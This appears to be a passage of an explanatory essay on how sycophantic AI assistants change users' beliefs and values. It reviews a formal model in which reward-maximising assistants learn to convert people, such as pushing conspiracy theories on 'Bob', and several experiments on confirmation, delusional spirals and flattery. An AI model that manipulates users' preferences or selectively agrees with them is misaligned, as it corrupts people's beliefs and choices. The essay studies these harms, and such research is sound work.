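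Manipulation may not require secrecy, however. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without their permission, and says it can work on people who know exactly what is happening. A gambler may understand how a slot machine keeps him playing and still keep playing. The paper contrasts manipulation with self-development, in which people change voluntarily by seeking out knowledge or experience.

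This standard fits our intuitions better than the others, but it handles some cases poorly. Reasoning can't be a strict requirement, because people come to love places, foods and other people without reasoning their way to it. An assistant could also change Carla's preferences about how her preferences change, by convincing her that people who insist on reasons are timid. Her permission is also worth less if she couldn't foresee what she was permitting.

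*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* makes a more radical objection. It argues that we call someone manipulated when we trace their action back to another person's free will instead of their own, but that this way of tracing actions doesn't match how minds work, because every desire has causes outside the person. Whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether we like it. The essay argues that an assistant that offers information and is indifferent to what people end up wanting wouldn't avoid the problem, because a good explainer can't be indifferent. Explaining something difficult means noticing where the listener is confused and working to change that, and a change in beliefs often changes desires too.

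This shows that we have no precise definition, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to program one into a very capable AI. It matters less when judging Carla's evening, because we can tell a patient discussion from a week of pressure and lost sleep even if we can't say exactly where one becomes the other.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers who train an assistant have to score its behaviour somehow, so they commit themselves to one of these standards even if they never discuss them. Carroll and colleagues built a model to show what follows. It extends the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which an assistant takes actions that move the world from one state to another and a fixed reward function scores each step. Training looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. In a *Dynamic Reward MDP*,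 the scoring can change as well:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions the assistant can take, and $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. The function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so a person can score the same step differently at different times.

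A person's cognitive state contains everything that affects how they evaluate the assistant's behaviour, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would infer from that person's feedback at the time. Such techniques don't separate the effects of preferences from those of beliefs and emotions. For example, they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. A change in $\theta$ could therefore be belief corruption, preference corruption or neither.

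A policy $\pi$ is *optimal with respect to* $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps that count. The person in state $\theta$ scores every step, even those at which they will have become someone else. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the person could reach.

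Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an assistant can push conspiracy theories on him or leave him alone. A push makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores a push at −100 and being left alone at 10, while converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. The situation is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob wants the assistant never to push, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants it always to push.

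Suppose engineers train the assistant to maximise Bob's moment-to-moment approval, with Bob rating each step in the state he is in at the time. The first push scores $-100$ because natural Bob rates it, but each later push scores 100. Over $H$ steps, constant pushing scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$, and leaving him alone scores $10H$.

| Steps | Always leave him alone | Always push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
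| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps and converts him if it is longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of cases with two cognitive states, in which the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best they could get without it, every optimal policy changes them when the horizon is long enough.

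Having natural Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer wouldn't settle the matter, because converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one state gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for a push, and in the other state gives 25 and 20. They would rather be left alone in both states, but an assistant that maximizes the total score pushes them anyway, because pushing keeps them in the state where all the scores are higher.

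### Keeping Bob as he was

Using Bob's initial preferences to score every step is an obvious repair, but it can keep him a believer. If he starts out natural, the assistant never shows him a conspiracy theory, but if he starts out as a believer, it shows them to him forever. If he stopped believing by chance, the assistant would convert him again against his current wishes, because only his initial scores count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not end it, because if the assistant has kept him a believer, he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

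A less extreme case is a therapy chatbot trained on what a client approves of at the start. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats this kind of obstruction as a problem alongside manipulation, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

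Serving someone's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

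### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that engineers might give an assistant. The objectives differ in who scores the assistant's behaviour.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | The assistant converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps | It pays to make people easier to please |
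| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | The assistant converts him, even over a single step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | He stays natural, or stays a believer | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the assistant | The assistant leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on how he would have changed anyway, and it still pushes the poet |
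| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the assistant may not alter how he changes | The assistant leaves him alone | It rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | The assistant leaves natural Bob alone but keeps pushing a believer | It allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen as the correct one | It depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
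| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that he could become | The assistant leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Current training methods tend to resemble the objectives that permit the most influence. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because they count clicks as users make them. Ordinary training on human ratings is similar to final reward, because raters score an answer after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have swayed them. One can also see this training as myopic, since it usually rewards only the next answer. We would expect sycophancy under either description.

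ParetoUD is the authors' own attempt to permit good influence without defining it. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every version of the person like the policy at least as much as an assistant that does nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is again the expected total as the person in state $\theta$ scores it. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to all the versions the person might become.

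The test works for someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may argue for either one. But each version of Bob objects to what the other wants, so the assistant isn't allowed to do anything. The test rules out any change that even one of a person's possible selves firmly objects to, however good the change is.

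The eight objectives don't cover every possibility. In particular, people in the model can't directly score the change from one cognitive state to another, so Bob can't say that he would accept new views from a book but not from a feed designed to hook him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Adding such scores would let the model represent how someone changed, but engineers would still have to decide which version of Bob gets to judge the process.

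### When the conspiracy theories are false

Most of us feel that converted Bob's approval shouldn't count. The mathematics can't explain why, because the same numbers also describe a case that looks different. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise while she is scrolling on her couch. She scores the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once it has energised her. Some people will think the trainer should nudge her, and others that it should respect her wish to be left alone. But anyone who would protect natural Bob and also nudge the tired woman needs a formula that uses more than these numbers.

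The conspiracy theories are false, which discredits converted Bob's approval. He presumably wants to see them because he thinks they reveal the truth. In that case his preference is instrumental and should fade once he learns they are false, so we can disregard his score of 100 without claiming that natural Bob has better values. The correct-beliefs remedy that Carroll and colleagues mention would have the same effect. Under it, the assistant would gain nothing by pushing the theories at any horizon if Bob approved only because he believed them.

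Now suppose the numbers are the same, but the videos are accurate and expose a fraud at the company where Bob has invested his savings. Natural Bob doesn't want to hear about it. We may still think that the assistant should respect his wishes, but we would hardly say that it corrupted his preferences by telling him. The same pattern of approval and disapproval now seems to favour converted Bob, only because what he learned from the videos is true.

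Finally, suppose the videos are horror films. Bob hates them and is appalled by the idea of becoming a fan, but after the first one he loves them. He isn't wrong about anything, and more information wouldn't bring his old and new tastes any closer together. To call his new taste corrupted, we have to appeal to how the assistant produced it or to what he had wanted for himself. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it is corrupted.

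Real conspiracy content can corrupt both beliefs and preferences. A believer who learns that the theories are false may still miss the outrage and the company of other believers. Correcting his beliefs reverses part of the change in his preferences, and we need a standard of legitimacy only to judge the part that remains.

Carla believed nothing false, so false beliefs can't explain any of the change in her preference. The details of her evening can still help us judge it. Suppose she had asked for help thinking about whether she was too cautious, the assistant put the case for security fairly, and a month later she can explain what changed her mind and still agrees with it. It would be hard to call that corruption, even though she would have ended up with a different preference without the assistant. If instead the assistant kept returning to the subject after she asked it to stop, and she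 can give no reason for her new attitude, her being happy about it shouldn't reassure us much. In cases between these, an investigator should report which standards the change meets and which it fails, because a verdict of "corrupted" alone would hide the value judgment behind it.

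## How to measure what sycophancy does to beliefs

We could tell that Ben's 50% was too high because we had evidence to compare it with. Experimenters can set up that comparison in advance. They pick a question whose answer they know, control the evidence people see, and ask how confident people are before and after talking to an assistant.

Several studies of sycophancy roughly follow this plan, and their results seem to conflict. In some, agreeable assistants made people overconfident. In one of the broadest, people who consulted an ordinary, measurably sycophantic assistant moved away from their first inclinations and made smaller errors. Understanding how agreement can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well helps show whether these results really conflict.

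### Examples that always fit

Gita is trying to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. She suspects "even numbers that go up in twos", but the real rule is any three even numbers. She tells an assistant her guess and asks for another example, and it gives her 8-10-12.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to someone in her position who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose Gita gives her rule and the broader rule a probability of 0.5 each. Under her rule, a sequence is certain to go up in twos. Under the broader rule, say that only one sequence in five would. After one such example, her confidence in her own rule should be

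$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.83,$$

and after a second it should be 0.96. She is now almost certain of a false rule, although her arithmetic is correct and the assistant has shown her only valid examples.

She mistakenly treats the examples as drawn at random from the sequences the real rule allows, but the assistant looked for sequences that fit her guess. It would have found one whichever rule was true, so the examples aren't evidence either way and she should have stayed at 0.5. An assistant that ignored her guess would have shown her something like 2-8-14 four times out of five, which would have disproved her theory.

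Batista and Griffiths also prove that an assistant of this kind teaches a population of such users nothing on average. Suppose many people have Gita's 50–50 beliefs, and half of them propose the narrow rule and half the broad one. Everyone who proposes the narrow rule sees a sequence in twos, and their belief in that rule rises to 0.83. Of those who propose the broad rule, a fifth happen to see a sequence in twos and also rise to 0.83, while the rest see one that rules out the narrow rule and fall to 0. The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.6 × 0.83, which is 0.5 again. With an assistant that ignored everyone's guesses, the average would have fallen to 0.17. A researcher who looked only at the average would see no change and miss all the people who had become confident of something false, so it is important to track individuals.

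They tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone started with the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds with an assistant running on GPT-5.1. In each round, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, then saw a new sequence. The rule was the same as Gita's, that all three numbers are even.

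The assistant had five versions. The first picked sequences that fit the person's guess, and the second picked sequences that did not fit it. The third worked through a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth was told to praise the person's thinking but not which sequences to show. The fifth was plain GPT-5.1 running the game.

With random sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did with plain GPT-5.1, close to the 8.4% with the version that deliberately confirmed guesses. The figure was 11.8% with the praising version and 14.1% with the disconfirming one. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 with plain GPT-5.1, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and 56.8 with random sequences.

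The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on whether people found the rule. The confirming and disconfirming assistants didn't differ significantly in how many people found it. But among people who never did, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. The confirming assistant had given these people no good reason to feel surer of a wrong answer, so this is a very pure case of belief corruption. One weakness is that 16% of people in the random-sequence group gave no final rating, against 2% in the confirming group, and they may have differed from those who stayed. People in the task also relied entirely on the assistant for evidence, which is rare outside a laboratory.

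### A hundred rounds with a yes-man

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 100 rounds rather than three to test whether sycophancy could produce a *delusional spiral*, in which someone's confidence in a falsehood keeps growing.

The simulated user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe. In each round she says either that they are safe or that they are dangerous, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. Vaccines are in fact safe, and each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to that and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, making something up if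 necessary. The user assumes every reply comes from an impartial chatbot.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. So she needs twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones to go from 50% to above 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users reached catastrophic confidence with an impartial chatbot. The share was already significantly higher when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, and it rose to half when all of them were. The chatbot agreed with whatever the user had said last, without trying to persuade her of anything, and her own early remarks decided which way she went.

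When Chandra and colleagues barred the chatbot from inventing evidence, spirals became rarer, but sycophancy still increased them. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant shows her a misleading item if either of its two items is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it shows her a misleading item only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. While she is evenly split, these average 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so often enough that most of the true items she sees are misleading. Three misleading items in a row at the start would take her past that point.

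Warning people about sycophancy also helped but didn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. She soon detected a chatbot that nearly always agreed with her. One that was sycophantic in 10–50% of its replies was harder to detect, and it still raised the rate of catastrophic spirals above the rate with an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that said only true things harmed this user more than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

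However, the increase must be small for a well-informed user. Ville's inequality, a general result in probability theory, implies that someone who starts at 50% and understands the chatbot correctly has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very low rate would affect many people among a billion users. But the dramatic spirals in their simulations come from the user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. She also never talks to a doctor or reads a newspaper. The model is good evidence that sycophancy can cause a spiral without any irrationality, but we can't infer from it how often real users spiral.

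### Gun control and self-esteem

Political opinions are harder to score because people disagree about the right answers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how extreme and how certain people's opinions became, in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, some with one instructed to question it, and some with an ordinary one. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

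*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. An ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Someone's opinion on gun control combines beliefs about what the laws would do with a ranking of safety and freedom, so a more extreme rating could reflect a change in either. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment helps to separate the two. It used versions of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that offered facts, and versions that only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeable one only when the chatbots offered facts. This suggests that most of the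 effect came from changes in beliefs, because if validation had strengthened people's values, it should have done so without facts. We can't be certain, because facts also direct attention, as Frank's case showed, and a person who hears only about burglaries may weigh safety more heavily for a while.

After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of agreement about politics provide hardly any evidence of how empathetic someone is, so this change is easier to call corruption than the change in their political views.

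### Students who kept their misconceptions

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) chose a task with right answers and had each participant use two chatbots, so that they could compare the same person's results with each. The 24 participants, undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, had 10 to 15 minutes to fix a faulty program with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, and the same time to fix another program with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers varied which chatbot came first and which program went with each chatbot.

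Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues scored these ratings in two ways. They counted the correct beliefs, and they averaged the ratings after reversing the sign for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. The average picks up changes that the count misses. A student whose confidence in a false statement drops from 80 to 10 has learned a lot but is still wrong in the count.

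The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, but the other score, the average, was about 22 points lower after the sycophantic one. This difference was much smaller for students who used chatbots heavily in daily life. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more agreeable.

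The sycophantic chatbot seems to have preserved misconceptions more than it created them. Students' wrong beliefs improved with the corrective chatbot but hardly changed with the sycophantic one. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot therefore lost little compared with where they started, but a good deal compared with what they would have learned from the corrective chatbot. The corrective chatbot had unusual help, though, because a separate model that had the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. Bo and colleagues also had students write down their own theories first. In pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, because there was no opinion to agree with.

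### An agreeable assistant that pulled people together

All the students worked with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added a comparison without one. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten of 30 decision problems. They took the problems from earlier work by other economists, so they couldn't hand-pick tasks that would favour one result. Some problems have a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill or updating a probability after a signal. Others depend on what people want, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how many dull counting jobs to take on for 25 cents each.

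Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide right away, talk to an ordinary assistant first, or talk first to an assistant with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and a typical conversation lasted three minutes.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices, and had another model check which ones came up in each conversation. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. It also tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

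To see what this did to people's decisions, they compared those who were leaning up (towards giving more money, say) with those who were leaning down. If $\beta_1$ is the effect of the conversation on the first group's choices and $\beta_2$ its effect on the second group's, then

$$\Delta\text{Polarization} = \beta_1 - \beta_2 = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216,$$

measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without an assistant. People leaning up ended lower than they otherwise would have, and people leaning down ended higher. Without an assistant, the two groups finished 1.03 standard deviations apart, so three minutes with a sycophantic assistant closed about a fifth of the gap.

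Choices that move together aren't always better, because an assistant could talk someone out of a sound first instinct. The tasks with correct answers show that this was not the main effect. On those tasks, people who had used the ordinary assistant had errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller and confidence that was 0.14 higher, as good advice should produce.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in depolarisation between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and non-moral ones. On the subjective tasks, we can't tell whether people's beliefs or preferences changed, since a change in either could lead someone to give a stranger more money. The tasks also didn't involve a person's own past conduct, where Cheng, Lee and colleagues found harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

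The results for the more sycophantic assistant rule out the idea that people simply ignore flattery and slanted arguments. This assistant was 59 points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning, and 77% of what it raised was supportive. The depolarisation almost disappeared, and the remaining difference of −0.03 from the no-chat group could easily be chance. This assistant also raised confidence more than the ordinary one did and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant. We would expect this combination if the extra sycophancy was distorting beliefs. But the extra sycophancy was offsetting the benefits of advice, and choices were still no more polarised than without any advice.

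Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% expected a sycophantic assistant to push people's choices further apart. Only 10% expected a depolarising effect as large as the real one, even though the comparison used a smaller version of the result (−0.13), based on people's certainty about their choices rather than the yes-or-no choices themselves. Just six experts predicted both that the assistant would pull choices together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect. The forecasts count against the suspicion that nobody would have expected harm in these tasks, though they don't make the result any more likely to be true.

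### Compared with what?

Conlon and Schwardmann's results could support opposite conclusions, depending on which conditions are compared. The gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations with no assistant, 0.81 with the ordinary one and 1.00 with the more sycophantic one. If they had tested only the two assistants, they would have concluded that sycophancy drives people apart, by 0.18. If they had left out the more sycophantic assistant, they would have concluded that a sycophantic assistant brings people together. Both conclusions are correct, but the first is about the effect of making an assistant more sycophantic and the second is about the effect of consulting one at all.

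Most of the apparent conflict between the studies has this source.

| Study | Compared the sycophantic assistant with | Where people's information came from | Length of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Assistants that showed random or disconfirming examples | Examples the assistant chose | Three rounds |
| Chandra and colleagues | An impartial chatbot | Items the chatbot chose | 100 simulated rounds |
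| Rathje and colleagues | A disagreeable chatbot, and a chat about pets | Their own knowledge and the chatbot | A brief conversation |
| Bo and colleagues | A chatbot that corrected misconceptions | The code, its test scores and the chatbot | 10–15 minutes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No conversation, and a more sycophantic assistant | The task description, their own thinking and the assistant | About three minutes |

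In experiments, more sycophantic assistants generally left people surer of their views, or less likely to correct them, than less sycophantic ones did. Compared with no discussion of the topic, though, an ordinary assistant didn't make people more extreme. Rathje and colleagues found this for gun control, and Conlon and Schwardmann for economic decisions.

The measured effect of a sycophantic assistant also depends on whether it is compared with a neutral assistant or a challenging one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) mainly compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and takes no side, because a difference between an affirming chatbot and a challenging one could come from either the affirmation or the challenge.

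The choice of baseline may also explain a null result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions. But people who talked to a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose some confidence than those who talked to the ordinary model. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, matching users' stated views 72% of the time on one standard test, so instructions to flatter could make less difference. Everyone talked to some version of the model, so we can't tell whether any version was better or worse than no conversation.

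Another difference is how much the assistant adds to what people already know. Gita's only evidence is the biased selection of examples she receives. Someone deciding how many counting jobs to accept can think of reasons herself. If she is leaning towards many, she has probably already thought of the pay, so hearing about it again adds little, but she may not have thought about how tiring the fiftieth table of numbers will be. An assistant that offers three reasons for her plan and two against could move her away from it, because only the two against are new to her. This is Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred explanation, and the smaller errors on objective tasks support it. They also found that the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, much as Rathje and colleagues found that facts mattered more than validation. To estimate the risk to someone's beliefs,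 then, we should look mainly at what the assistant left out and whether the person had another way of learning it.

The experiments with real people were also short. Naveed and Fain allowed at most seven exchanges per topic, but in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a simulated user needs at least twelve replies to reach 99% confidence. These experiments would probably miss spirals of that kind even if they were common.

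The assistant may change over a long conversation too. In the audit *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-powered personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology, and both systems adjusted political information to the views they could infer. Researchers at Penn State also found that a model mirrored users' politics more when the conversation let it guess them accurately, and one of them noted that we don't yet know the effects of extended use. But more context doesn't always lead to more agreement about facts. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a profile of the user. This made the models more emotionally validating, but they also challenged the user's assumptions more often when their role was to give advice, and gave in to the user more easily when their role was to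 debate.

In a long conversation, it is also hard to tell who is influencing whom, because a user's false belief draws agreement from the chatbot, and that agreement may then strengthen the belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers a statistical method for separating these influences. The method uses all the earlier messages to predict whether each new one will endorse a delusion. It separately estimates the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and the influence of each on their own later messages, including how strong each influence is and how fast it fades. It can therefore distinguish a chatbot that briefly encourages a belief from one whose encouragement still matters twenty messages later. The method can't replace random assignment, because something outside the conversation might be strengthening the belief, but researchers can apply it to conversations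 that an ethics board would not let them stage.

### When agreeing less means learning less

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give a reason to be careful about correcting sycophancy by making assistants yield less to their users. They study *factual sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject because the user seems to believe it. They argue that this is better understood as a fault in *in-context updating* than as approval-seeking, the usual explanation. In-context updating is the useful process by which a model revises its answers when it gets new information in a conversation. On this view, a user's bare assertion is evidence, but the model gives it too much weight.

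Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of the right answer to a question with two options, or odds of 9 to 1. The user, who is right about such questions 60% of the time, disagrees. That should divide the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and leave the assistant 86% sure. If a textbook that is right 95% of the time disagreed instead, the odds should fall by a factor of 19, and the assistant should change its answer. A sycophantic assistant treats the user like the textbook and changes its answer for both. If its developers then weaken its response to every correction, so that the factor of 19 becomes its square root, about 4.4, the assistant stays 67% sure of its own answer whoever disagrees. It no longer gives in to the user, but it also keeps its answer when the textbook disagrees.

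Shapira and colleagues found several signs that real models work somewhat like this. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer even when the claim didn't come from the user. They did so more often when it came from an expert or a reference work, and when the source's stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models change their answers only to please the user. However, unsupported claims swayed the models more when they came from the user than when they came from a neutral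 third party.

Models that resisted users also tended to resist good sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in this test, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion would have corrected it. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a sycophancy benchmark alone. Prompts that told a model not to defer to its user also lowered its use of credible sources.

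Researchers tested whether sycophancy and accepting corrections from credible sources depend on the same weights in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should most reduce sycophantic answers while leaving ordinary answers alone. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general abilities barely changed. But the models also became worse at accepting corrections from credible sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When they repeated the search using only reliable sources and no user opinions, they found about a third of the same weights.

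An overlap of a third is substantial, but repeating the original search with fresh examples recovered 70–85% of the weights, so the two behaviours are probably not identical. Shapira and colleagues tested only simple remedies and call for methods that separate the two behaviours, which more targeted training might still do. Their argument is limited to factual claims, because they found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for people's work or validation of their moral views. The argument doesn't conflict with the earlier evidence that training on ratings encourages sycophancy, since that training could have taught the models to give users too much weight.

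A sycophancy score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how often the assistant accepts a correction when it should. Suppose Ben knows that his only competitor closed last week and tells an assistant that his chances have improved. An assistant that won't change its view could talk him out of a true belief.

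## How to measure what assistants do to values

The clearest experiments on beliefs used questions with known answers, but there is no known correct answer to how much Carla should care about security. Researchers who study values can only check whether people's answers change after a conversation, and whether they change more than those of similar people who had a different conversation or none. Several experiments have found such shifts, but whether they are changes in values depends on what the answers measure.

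### Vignettes, portraits and intentions

A *moral vignette* is a short description of an act, which people rate for how wrong it is. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. Someone who lowers their rating from 7 to 5 may object to corporal punishment less than before, or may now be imagining a light tap instead of a hard blow. People have to imagine most of the facts when a vignette is only one sentence long, so their rating can change because their beliefs about the case changed. People can also change their judgment of one act without changing the priorities behind it.

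Psychologists often measure the priorities themselves with Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It contains 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each one is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The portraits cover 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's original ten. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. *Openness to change*, which includes independence, lies opposite *conservation*, which includes security and tradition. *Self-enhancement*, which covers achievement and power, lies opposite *self-transcendence*, which is concern for other people and nature. Openness to change and self-enhancement make up *personal focus*, and the other two make up *social focus*. Ana, who ranks independence above security, would lean towards openness to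 change.

People use rating scales differently, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Someone who answers 5 to everything then has the same profile as someone who answers 3 to everything, as they should, because neither ranks any value above another. But the subtraction can mislead. Suppose Hana fills in a 19-item version before and after a conversation, and the second time she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changes nothing else. Her average rises by 3/19, or 0.16, so her adjusted score for self-transcendence falls by 0.16, although she cares about other people as much as before.

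The portraits don't include facts about a particular case, so an inflated view of one business should barely affect how someone answers. This makes them better evidence about values than a vignette, but they still don't isolate terminal preferences. Hana may think money would keep her family safe, and so identify with someone who wants to be rich. Or she may believe the ambitious portraits describe her because an assistant told her she is ambitious.

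Researchers also ask about *behavioural intentions*, such as how willing someone is to apologise. These answers are closer to what people do, but like actions they depend on both beliefs and desires, and people can say they would apologise without having to do it. To show with any of these instruments that a terminal preference had changed, we would have to correct people's beliefs or stipulate the facts, and then ask again. None of the following experiments did this.

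### A chatbot told to shift moral ratings

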